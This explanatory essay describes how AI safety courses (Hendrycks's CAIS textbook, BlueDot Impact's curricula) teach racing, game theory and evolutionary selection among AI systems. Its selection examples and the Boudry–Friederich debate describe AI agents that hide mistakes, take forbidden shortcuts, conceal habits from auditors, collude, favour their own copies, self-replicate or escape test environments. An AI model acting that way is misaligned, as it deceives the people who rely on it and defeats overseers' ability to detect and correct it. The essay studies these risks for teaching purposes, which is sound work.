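# How AI safety courses teach game theory, racing and multi-agent risk

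## What is a collective action problem, and what does the CAIS textbook teach about it?

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. For example, each fishing crew gains from a bigger catch, but together the crews deplete the fish they all depend on. Economists, biologists and scholars of war have long studied these problems. People who teach AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, study them too, because some dangers from AI would remain even if each system were reliable on its own. A company may hurry a product to market because a rival might get there first. A state may let software control a weapon because it expects its enemy to do the same. AI systems may also bargain or fight with one another while few people are watching.

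Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024 online, 2025 in print), illustrates the idea with a forest in Northern California whose trees average more than 350 feet. Growing taller gets a tree more sunlight only if it overtops its neighbours, and it uses up resources and makes the tree less stable. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light and use fewer resources. But a tree that stayed short while the others grew would be shaded, so they all grow tall. Trees are a good first example because they have no intentions, so they show that a result can be bad for everyone without anyone meaning harm.

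### Two developers and one table

The usual tool for analysing such situations is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two companies, A and B, might be building competing AI models. Each can be careful, testing at length and delaying a release when the tests find faults, or it can race, releasing quickly and spending less on safety. The table gives each company's payoff, with A's first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

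| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

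The outcome in which both companies race is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. If A became careful while B kept racing, A would drop from 2 to 1. Both companies would do better if both were careful, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, because either could move from 3 to 4 by racing. A two-party game is a prisoner's dilemma if each party does best by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. In Hendrycks's version, Alice and Bob each serve one year if both keep silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years.

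Both companies can understand the table and still end up at 2. A promise to be careful doesn't help if breaking it has no consequences, but changing the payoffs does. In the developers' table, racing gains a company exactly one point whatever its rival does, so a fine worth more than one point would make care the best reply in both columns. Hendrycks works through a harder case, in which confessing carries a penalty equal to three years in jail. Alice saves only one year by confessing when Bob is silent, so the penalty removes that temptation, but she saves five when Bob confesses, so there the penalty is too small. The new game has two equilibria, one where both stay silent and one where both confess, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. A regulator who wants to rule out the bad equilibrium therefore has to set a fine that exceeds the larger temptation.

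Payoffs also change when the parties care about each other. If A valued B's points as much as its own, it would compare the totals, which are 6 when both are careful, 5 when one races and 4 when both race. Being careful would then be A's best choice whatever B did.

### The longest chapter of the textbook

Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. His textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is a useful point of comparison for other courses because its longest chapter is on collective action problems. In the publisher's listing, that chapter, chapter 7, has 84 of the book's roughly 494 pages. The chapter on machine ethics is second with 79, and the one on governance, where a reader might expect to find arms races, has 49.

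Game theory takes up about 34 of the 84 pages. Cooperation, conflict and evolutionary pressures get 13 to 15 pages each, and a short introduction and conclusion fill the rest.

Hendrycks introduces game theory with a game between Alice and Bob, then has the players repeat it. Repetition can make cooperation rational, because a player who defects in one round can expect punishment in a later one. This doesn't work when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect in it. What they do in the second-to-last round then can't affect the final one, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about when the game will end stops this chain of reasoning.

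His main current example is the release of chatbots. Some companies held theirs back over worries such as the spread of false information. Others released theirs and won attention and investment, and the hesitant companies then hurried their own products out. Hendrycks interprets the early releases as a switch from cooperating to defecting. This interpretation is right only if the companies would all have preferred that everyone wait, which he assumes without giving evidence. He also offers other models of the race, including an auction in which companies bid the amount of risk they will tolerate.

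With many parties, the problem takes the form of free riding. Each member of a group can give something up to help produce a benefit for all, or enjoy the benefit without contributing. In a large group, one member's contribution makes little difference, so a member who withholds it keeps what they would have given up and loses almost nothing. Hendrycks applies this to group projects and climate change, and then to firms that replace workers with AI. He argues that every firm might prefer an economy that people still control, yet each gains an edge by automating before its competitors do.

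The part on cooperation covers five ways cooperation can arise: repeated meetings, reputation, competition between groups, kinship, and institutions that reward and punish. For repeated meetings, Hendrycks gives the rule *w* > *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of helping, *b* is the benefit to the one helped, and *w* is the probability that the two will meet again. In the developers' table, being careful lowers a company's score by one point whatever the rival does and raises the rival's by two, so *c*/*b* is one half, and care can be the better choice if the chance of another round is above one half. The same threshold follows directly from the table. A company that breaks a truce gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and, if the rival never forgives it, loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). When the chance of another round is above one half, the company should expect more than one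 later round, so it should expect to lose more points than it gains by breaking the truce.

Cooperation among AI systems, however, could be bad for people. Hendrycks gives an example based on kinship. An animal may help a relative at its own expense because they share many genes, and evolution favors this help when relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*. Similarly, an AI system might make back-ups or variants of itself and share computing resources with them ahead of other systems and humans. Two exact copies would presumably count as fully related, but Hendrycks does not explain how to measure relatedness between models that merely resemble each other, so the rule can't be used to calculate when they would help each other.

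One of Hendrycks's tables on institutions also doesn't support his text. He borrows the "Pacifist's dilemma" from the psychologist Steven Pinker to explain why rational parties so often choose conflict when no outside power keeps the peace. In Hendrycks's figures, two peaceful parties get 105 each, an aggressor who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 10, the neighbour gets −100, and two aggressors get −50 each. With these payoffs, a party does better by fighting only if it expects to be attacked. It has no reason to attack a neighbour who is sure to stay peaceful. This is a problem of trust, like Alice and Bob's game after the penalty, and is milder than the problem the developers face.

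The next part covers conflict, which is puzzling because it destroys value that the parties could have shared. Hendrycks explains this with a lawsuit. A customer trips in a shop and sues the owner for $40,000, with a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $10,000 in legal fees. On average, the customer would gain $14,000 from going to court (0.6 × 40,000 − 10,000), and the owner would lose $34,000 (0.6 × 40,000 + 10,000). Any settlement between those sums is better for both than a trial, and the $20,000 range equals their combined legal fees.

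The two sides may still end up in court if they disagree about the odds of winning. If the customer put her chances at 90 per cent and the owner put them at 30, she would refuse anything under $26,000 and he would refuse to pay more than $22,000. Doubt that an agreement will last can also prevent a settlement. Hendrycks gives the example of the United States and China. If Washington expects China's military to grow stronger, it may doubt that an agreement on AI reached today will bind Beijing later, so a deal that looks fair now loses its value. He concedes that historians dispute the ancient precedent for this reasoning, the war between Sparta and a rising Athens. The argument also assumes that no higher authority can enforce the agreement.

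A table in this part links conflict back to racing. Two rivals can each defend or strike first. Each gets 2 if both defend and 1 if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Every payoff is one point lower than in the game between the two developers, so the best replies are the same and both rivals strike.

In the last part, Hendrycks explains evolutionary pressures by imagining a population of foxes that share food freely. When food is scarce, one fox steals from the common store and feeds her own young, who survive while others starve. If the young inherit the habit, thieves make up more of the next generation, and after enough lean years the sharers are gone. Hendrycks expects competition to affect AI systems in a similar way if they vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. He adds that the effect is weaker when food is plentiful, because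 a thief gains little and the group may punish her. He concludes that people could reduce the danger by easing the competition or changing which systems succeed.

CAIS makes the claim more firmly in some places than in others. In the introduction to the printed chapter, it states flatly that natural selection "will promote AIs that behave selfishly". On the web page that opens the same chapter, *Collective Action Problems*, it says that Darwinian ideas "may also provide a useful lens" on how people could lose control of AI.

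Evolutionary pressures also appear in chapter 1, an informal overview of catastrophic risks. Its section on the AI race has three parts, which cover military competition, corporate competition and evolution. The evolution part fills about five of the section's 14 pages, and in it Hendrycks concludes that the AIs themselves would win the race, rather than any company or country. Students assigned only the overview would therefore still encounter the evolutionary argument, but without the 34 pages of game theory that precede it in chapter 7.

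### How to compare courses

Participants are expected to do all of a course's required reading, but optional reading is only recommended, so a topic that appears only in optional reading may not reach many of them. If one course requires a paper on racing and another lists it as optional, they do not teach it to the same degree.

Where a course gives its hours, time is a better measure of emphasis than the number of titles. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the announcement of its free online course, described nine weeks of small-group discussion with readings and lecture videos, then a four-week project, at around five hours a week. The nine weeks come to about 45 hours for eight chapters. If time had been divided in proportion to pages, chapter 7 would have had about seven and a half hours. If a facilitator had given it a single week, its 84 pages, the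 videos and the discussion would have had to fit into five hours. Page counts therefore indicate emphasis only roughly, and are a poor guide to what people had time to read. Some other courses print estimated minutes beside each reading, which allows a closer comparison.

Online courses change without notice, so a claim that a course omits a subject is safe only for the day on which someone saved the page. The online version of the CAIS textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, has changed in this way. By December 2025 its reading list for chapter 7 included *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, which the printed list lacks. In July 2026 its table of contents listed appendices on evolutionary game theory and further mechanisms of cooperation after the printed chapters.

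Even a complete, dated syllabus shows only what a teacher assigned. A facilitator may spend an hour on an argument that isn't in the readings, and participants may skip the required reading.

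## How does the evolutionary argument differ from the game theory?

In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each company races because it compares its options and picks the better one. According to the evolutionary argument, competition will favour AI systems with selfish traits even if nobody makes such a comparison or intends the result, because those systems will spread further than others. Hendrycks (2023) explains the argument at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and section 7.5 of his textbook gives a shorter version.

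### Four premises

The first three premises are variation, resemblance to earlier versions and unequal spread, the same conditions that the textbook illustrates with foxes. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated them, and none requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Early browsers differed, and each new version built on the last. Users left Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow and unsafe, and Chrome spread instead. Microsoft now builds its own browser on the same technology as Chrome.

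He argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. They will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things, and because several different models together make fewer mistakes than one. They will inherit because developers copy, adjust and imitate existing systems, and even a model trained from scratch reuses older designs and data. Some will spread more than others because people adopt what is useful or only appears useful, and keep what they can't easily remove. If one agent is easy to switch off and a firm's daily work depends on another, the firm will probably switch off the first.

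The fourth premise is that the traits that spread will tend to be selfish. A selfish system, whatever its motive, is one that increases its own spread, often at the expense of others, as a cuckoo does when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread because agents with weaker rules have more options. An agent that must never break the law and an agent that only has to avoid getting caught behave alike most of the time. But when breaking the law would be profitable and go undetected, only the second agent can do it, so it earns its owner a little more, and the owner's rivals copy it.

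Natural selection doesn't always produce selfishness, since animals help one another, but Hendrycks argues that the usual causes of altruism would not protect people. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return. Kinship, as in the textbook, would lead AI systems to favour each other. (He states the rule for kin selection backwards in this paper, saying that help evolves when its cost-benefit ratio exceeds relatedness, but humans and AI systems share so little that his conclusion still holds.) Groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete mixed groups once humans added nothing. Morality would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people and AI systems act on them, and he thinks relying on all three would be foolish.

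Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. He says an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a shorter restatement of the argument, applies the word to systems that help people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. By this standard, an obedient program that replaces typists is selfish. This broad sense makes the fourth premise nearly true by definition, since whatever spreads at someone's expense qualifies. The danger comes mostly from systems that deceive people or resist removal, and the claim that these will spread most needs separate evidence.

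### Ten agents in a thousand

Suppose firms use 1,000 AI agents for office work. Ten of them are self-serving. They hide mistakes and take forbidden shortcuts, which makes them look slightly more productive. The other 990 are cautious. In each round, the firms replace every cautious agent with ten copies of itself and every self-serving agent with eleven. After one round there are 9,900 cautious agents and 110 self-serving ones. The ratio of self-serving to cautious agents has risen from 1:99 to 1:90, and it grows by the same factor of 1.1 in every round. After *n* rounds the ratio is 1.1ⁿ/99, which first exceeds 1 in round 49, when self-serving agents become the majority.

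| Round | Self-serving share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 6.4% |
| 30 | 15% |
| 40 | 31% |
| 49 | 52% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 80 | 95% |

Self-serving agents would be easy to miss in the early rounds. An inspector who sampled ten agents after round 20 would find no self-serving ones about half the time. Self-serving agents would become the majority in about 50 years if firms replaced their agents once a year, or in seven weeks if they replaced them daily. Hendrycks expects rounds to become very short, because AI systems that can edit their own code might eventually change it hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

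The firms in this example copied what seemed to work. Nobody chose to be selfish, and the agents didn't need to understand competition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two companies know they are racing and would both prefer not to. Here, every firm may be satisfied with its agents, and the harm may fall on people who never dealt with them. A promise between firms to be careful would also do nothing about a habit that none of them had noticed.

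The two kinds of analysis overlap in evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies that score well become more common. Racing always scores higher in the developers' payoff table, so it would spread if companies imitated high scorers, even if nobody had worked out the best reply. But evolutionary game theory takes the payoffs as given. The evolutionary argument adds a claim about the real payoffs, which is that deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown will earn AI systems more copies. Some writers don't separate these ideas. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, an online essay, lists "coordination problems" and "social dilemmas" among the alternative names for harmful selection pressures.

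### Penalties and other counter-measures

A copying penalty as large as the advantage stops the spread. If auditors delete one in eleven self-serving copies, each self-serving agent leaves ten successors, the same as a cautious one, and the self-serving share stays at 1 per cent. If they delete one in five, the ratio of self-serving to cautious agents falls by 12 per cent a round and the trait dies out. If a penalty that only cancels the advantage begins after round 49, it holds the share at 52 per cent. The auditors must also tell the two kinds apart, since deleting one in eleven of all copies would leave the share unchanged.

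Concealment is the harder problem. Suppose the auditors delete one in five of the self-serving agents they can recognise each round, but one self-serving agent in a thousand hides its habits perfectly. The recognisable ones disappear, while the hidden ones start at one agent in 100,000, keep their 10 per cent advantage and make up more than half the population by round 121. The audit delays this outcome by 72 rounds, but the self-serving agents that remain are the ones auditors can't recognise.

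Hendrycks expects something like this, so he proposes several layers of protection, though he concedes that each has holes. One layer is the objective that developers use in training. He warns that AI systems exploit loopholes in objectives, such as a boat-racing program that learned to circle through the same three targets for points and never finished the course. He also suggests a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain over what a system should do, so that the system doesn't push a single value to an extreme.

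Objectives can reward a system only for behaviour that testers see. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted on the road, and an AI system might also behave differently once testing ends. Hendrycks therefore wants to add safeguards inside the system. An "artificial conscience" would examine the actions an agent is considering and block unacceptable ones, and other tools would inspect its neural network for hidden plans.

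The last layer is institutions. Besides government regulation, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of many AI systems that, with human help, would restrain any system that tries to dominate. It would work only while no member was stronger than the rest combined, and he accepts that the members might collude against people. In the copying example, better objectives would mean fewer self-serving agents at the start, a conscience would remove the advantage of a shortcut, and institutions would impose the penalty.

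### Few models and tangled family trees

The premise that agents vary is open to doubt because a few companies may supply the models beneath most agents. A thousand agents might then be copies of two or three models, leaving selection few differences to act on. However, Hendrycks expects users to customise their systems, and Rob Brooks, in an article reprinted in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, says that every new model adds to the variation. Agents that share a model can also differ in their instructions and tools. Concentration still weakens the argument, because a few companies could correct a bad trait everywhere at once, but it also means that a fault in one widely used model would reach all its users without any selection.

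In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the most detailed published reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that natural selection explains less about AI than about animals. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which tangles the family trees of products, and engineers often redesign a system in one step. The second reason is stronger, because an engineer who understands a fault can remove it at once. Borrowing could just as easily help a bad trait spread, since rivals can copy a profitable shortcut even if the company that first used it never wins the market.

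Hendrycks answers that retention needs only some similarity between one generation and the next. That is enough for selection to occur, but not for a particular trait to take over. In the example, if retraining removes the self-serving habit from more than one copy in eleven, each self-serving agent leaves fewer than ten self-serving successors, and the habit dies out. If it removes the habit from 5 per cent of copies, the share of self-serving agents levels off at 45 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how often undesirable habits survive retraining.

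### Who decides what to copy?

Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the fourth premise. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. Natural selection in the broad sense includes this kind of breeding. Selfishness is expected only from selection in the narrow sense, which is blind because no intelligent agent decides which individuals reproduce. They accuse Hendrycks of using the broad sense to show that selection applies to AI and the narrow sense to predict what it will produce. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because, he says, it has little theoretical importance in biology.

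They are right on this point, because Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will spread but don't determine which ones. If buyers noticed and disliked self-serving agents, and copied the cautious ones 10 per cent more, the same arithmetic would show the 1 per cent shrinking. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeding doesn't guarantee safety either, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing.

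Hendrycks's strongest reply is that people can select only for what they see. They reward answers that look right, so they may end up with systems that flatter them or hide inconvenient facts. Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that understands the selection and pretends to be docile. They object that such an agent must already be selfish, so the explanation is circular. Their objection works against using deception to explain where selfishness comes from, but deception could still explain how it lasts. The example begins with ten self-serving agents, and the result is the same whether they came from a training error or a careless user's instructions.

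Biologists have also challenged the comparison with breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes and answers their objections, including the objection that no single breeder is in charge now that many people can copy and modify freely available models. He replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs without central control, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This reply works only if tastes differ, because buyers who all want more output for less money will favour the same traits.

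Müller and colleagues also argue that even if a company selects for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement or for skill at evading filters. Boudry replies that the harm would come from human intentions such as profit-making, as with addictive cigarettes, and not from blind evolution. His reply concerns how to describe the process, so someone could accept it and be just as worried about the outcome.

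The most serious objection to their argument is that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI systems for intelligence. The NESS (2026), a blog, notes that humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Boudry points to chess computers, which far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. But chess programs are weak evidence about agents that can plan and handle money, because, as he and Friederich write, they have narrow goals and no conception of themselves.

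The history of other dangerous technologies gives the breeding view more support. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Nuclear power also became safer, though critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Hendrycks cites a trend in the other direction within AI, from the chess program Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could read, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. That trend shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show systems becoming selfish. The airline comparison is also limited, because passengers have a strong reason to avoid careless airlines, whereas a firm may gain from an agent's shortcuts that harm strangers. Where that happens, safety depends more on liability and regulation than on customers' preferences.

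### Agents that copy themselves

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral", would be a grave danger. Tierra, a simulated world, provides some experimental evidence of what blind selection can do to software. Small programs in it copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and over many generations parasites and deception have evolved. Because researchers kept Tierra confined to its own environment, it doesn't show how likely such selection is to begin elsewhere.

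Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close current AI is to that state. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, as a step towards it. Boudry replies that humans still choose the tests that determine which versions survive. A reader commenting on his later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had already broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That is evidence of agents escaping control, but for selection to occur, they would also need to reproduce over many generations and pass on whatever helped them escape.

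Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks some will probably get loose. He also accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He treats the several large animals that humans drove to extinction as an exception, because they were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI systems would face obedient ones bred to hunt them. This defence requires people to keep the hunters obedient while selecting them for greater skill, which Müller and colleagues doubt is possible.

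## How do BlueDot Impact's courses teach the race between AI developers?

BlueDot Impact is a London-based nonprofit, founded in 2022, that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, mainly for working professionals. Participants usually read for two or three hours a week, then discuss the reading online for two hours in a group of about eight with a facilitator who knows the field.

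BlueDot Impact gives inconsistent totals for the people it has trained. In July 2026 it described itself as having trained over 5,000 professionals since 2022, but the page for its introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, gives both 12,000 people and "10,000+ alumni". Some of these figures may be out of date, or the lowest may leave out students. In 2024 BlueDot claimed 2,000 alumni on the page for its *AI Governance Course*, which it then ran under the brand name AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot doesn't break any of these totals down by course, so they don't show how many people studied the race between AI developers. The totals may also leave out people who took versions run by student societies and workplace groups.

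BlueDot first taught the race between AI developers as part of one week near the end of a course on alignment. By 2026, the race was the opening unit of the course that most participants take first.

### One week near the end

BlueDot grew out of Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Its early course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, was named for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. The course was about alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what their creators intend. The AI researcher Richard Ngo compiled the curriculum. In his 2022 version, the first six weeks mostly covered how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal and how people could train, supervise or inspect it. Week 7 covered governance, careers advice and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal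 agent would reason. In the first three weeks, the only reading with "racing" in its title was an optional 110-minute podcast conversation between Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In early 2023 participants could skip governance. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds lists governance as the default topic for week 7, with about 80 minutes of material, and agent foundations as the alternative, with about 100 minutes. By his figures, a group that kept the default spent 12 per cent of its reading time in weeks 1 to 7 on governance. Reynolds, who had worked as a facilitator on the course, preferred governance, but his group chose agent foundations.

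Groups that kept the default read Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), which a participant put at the top of her week 7 notes, *AGISF* (2023). Dafoe, who founded the research group Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that people usually look for harm from AI in accidents and misuse, and so overlook harm from the way a technology changes everyone's incentives. When competition is intense and safety reduces performance, developers cut corners on safety. Dafoe extends this to other things people value that reduce performance, such as privacy or equality, and calls the result value erosion.

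In the table of two developers, this means that "racing" could stand for giving up any value that slows a company down. The argument depends on a real trade-off between that value and speed. The safety record of competing airlines suggests that competition alone doesn't make companies give up a value that customers will pay for, so Dafoe's point applies best to values whose loss harms people other than the customers.

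### A governance course without a week on racing

BlueDot's separate governance course covered racing more fully. Its launch announcement, *AI Governance Course*, describes an 11-week programme with eight weeks of readings and a final project. Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists the readings for a later round. Five of the eight weeks had a reading relevant to racing, though no week was about it.

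| Week | Reading | Minutes for the whole week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sharon Goldman's news article on AI agents and the "generative AI race" (2023) | 80 |
| 3 | *Avoiding Extreme Global Vulnerability as a Core AI Governance Problem* (2022) | 80 |
| 5 | Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) | 100 |
| 6 | *Overviews of Some Basic Models of Governments and International Cooperation* (2022) | 100 |
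| 7 | Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) | 60 |

BlueDot's staff wrote the week 3 reading. According to a summary by TYPE III AUDIO, which recorded the course readings, they say that one company releasing a dangerous system may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if that company means well. They give two reasons why a company might release one. It might misjudge the system's safety, because it's hard to tell whether an advanced system is safe. It might also face "winner-take-all" competition, in which a company that expects to get nothing for coming second has less to lose by cutting corners.

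The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly judge a dangerous system to be safe. If ten companies each have a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If haste raises each company's chance to 10 per cent, the total rises to about 65 per cent. Real mistakes would probably be less independent because companies use similar tests, and that would lower the total. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a company can cause this harm without any temptation to defect. An agreement that binds nine of the ten companies would also leave everyone exposed to the tenth.

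Karnofsky's essay is about what a careful developer should do in that position. He compares developing powerful AI to crossing a minefield where anyone's mistake can hurt everybody. A developer that slows down to look for mines is less likely to step on one, but it may let less careful developers get ahead. Karnofsky looks for things a careful developer can do besides speeding up or slowing down, such as sharing safety methods, helping to set up monitoring and using its AI systems to defend against dangerous ones. He doesn't claim that these remove the tradeoff. A company could use the same reasoning to justify racing, since almost every developer believes it is one of the careful ones.

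Grace objects to the assumption that slowing down is hopeless. She lists technologies that people have held back even though someone stood to gain from them, including human cloning. She also questions whether "arms race" is the right description, because a race makes sense only if the winner gets something worth having. If the system would probably kill the people who built it, a developer does better by stopping even if its rival carries on, so racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Of the authors on this reading list, she came closest to testing the race model instead of just using it, but BlueDot assigned her piece in week 7, when students had 60 minutes for five required readings.

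### Two games by name

The week 6 reading on basic models comes closest to formal game theory among BlueDot Impact's known materials. BlueDot compiled it for newcomers, mostly from short introductory videos on governments, coordination problems and international security. In a few paragraphs on AI after the videos, BlueDot's staff distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects.

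The staff write that if unsafe AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the situation, for instance by deterring defection. If it is an assurance game, the parties already have a reason to signal credibly that they will cooperate, and enough assurance will lead them to cooperate.

Changing one payoff in the developers' table is enough to turn one game into the other. Suppose a company that races against a careful rival gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed release damages its reputation. Two careful companies still get 3 each, so neither gains by switching to racing. But a careful company whose rival races still gets only 1, against 2 if it races too, so each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*, A's average payoff is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from being careful and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from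 racing, so being careful is better when *q* is above two-thirds. An inspection scheme that convinced A that B was likely enough to be careful could therefore make A careful too, without any fine. In the original table, racing is better for A whatever the value of *q*.

The staff add a problem that affects states in particular: they care about relative gains, or how well they do compared with their rivals. A state that cared only about its lead would score 0 in the developers' table whether both sides were careful or both raced, so even a perfectly enforceable treaty requiring care wouldn't attract it. Real states also care about their own welfare, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how a treaty that would help both sides could still fail.

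Promises are also hard to rely on. A country that got an advanced system first might have no reason to keep its promise to use it for everyone's benefit. BlueDot's staff suggest, as an ambitious possibility, that states could build AI in jointly controlled projects, because institutions that share power are an unusually strong way to make a commitment binding. They are more hopeful about verification, since major governments have large intelligence services that would make it hard for companies and states to hide a very large AI project. The same week included Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take To Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes monitoring the chips developers use to check whether they follow rules on large training runs.

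Week 6 had four readings in 100 minutes, so participants had time to learn little more than the names of the two games. The staff wrote about both games conditionally and left participants to decide which one describes AI.

The governance course later added two texts by the Center for AI Safety. The podcast feed for the readings, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, includes a short web version of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which treats the AI race as one of four categories of danger. The feed also includes a section on rogue AIs from chapter 1 of Hendrycks's textbook, but it doesn't currently include chapter 7, which covers game theory.

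BlueDot last updated the course in April 2025, according to BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course*. By then the last unit of readings concentrated on remedies. BlueDot Impact's *Proposals to Govern AI* allots two hours and ten minutes to eight required readings. They include proposals for international institutions, controls on computing power and a long halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. One of the eight, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), is by Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

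### AGI Strategy puts the race first

AGI Strategy is now the course BlueDot recommends to beginners. It takes 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks. BlueDot promises in the course description to consider the incentives that companies and governments face. The unit titles changed between two copies of the syllabus from 2026, both saved on pages titled *Start Contributing*.

| Unit | 12 March 2026 | 27 September 2026 |
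|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing to a Better Future | The Race to AGI |
| 2 | Drivers of AI Progress | Drivers of AI Progress |
| 3 | Pathways to Harm | Pathways to Harm |
| 4 | Defence in Depth | Strategies for the AGI Transition |
| 5 | Start Contributing | Start Contributing |

BlueDot Impact's *Start Contributing* showed that in March the session on the race was called "Steering the race to AGI" and took 45 of its unit's 130 minutes. The unit was named after the race, but participants spent more time imagining a good future. Unit 3 offered a choice of four threats, including gradual disempowerment, which took 85 minutes. Participants who chose one threat had 9.5 to 10.5 hours of timed material in the first four units, and the race session made up 7 or 8 per cent of it.

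A copy of BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future* from April allots 45 minutes to three required readings. One is Sigal Samuel's 2024 Vox article *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*. Samuel uses the example of Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put safety first. She describes how it nevertheless worked to weaken a proposed safety law in California and gathered training data from websites whose owners objected. She attributes this to financial and competitive pressure rather than hypocrisy. Developing advanced AI takes vast sums of money, investors expect a return, and a company that falls behind loses its influence over the industry. She concludes that good intentions can't withstand these pressures and that governments have to change the incentives.

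This is the lesson of the prisoner's dilemma without the payoff table. The players' characters don't affect which strategy is dominant, but a penalty can change it. However, one company's conduct is weak evidence for the general claim. Anthropic could have opposed parts of the law because it thought they were badly drafted, and a company may also behave badly for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Samuel's remedy also needs a government with authority over the competitors, which doesn't exist when the competitors are states.

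*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) deals with that harder case. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote it for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that if a state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat could discourage states from racing for dominance.

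In game-theoretic terms, sabotage is a penalty that rivals impose because no regulator can. In the developers' table, a developer gains one point by racing. If the racer would lose *s* points to sabotage and thinks the probability of sabotage is *p*, the threat deters racing when *p* × *s* is greater than 1. For example, if the racer would lose three points, the threat works when the racer thinks the probability is greater than one in three.

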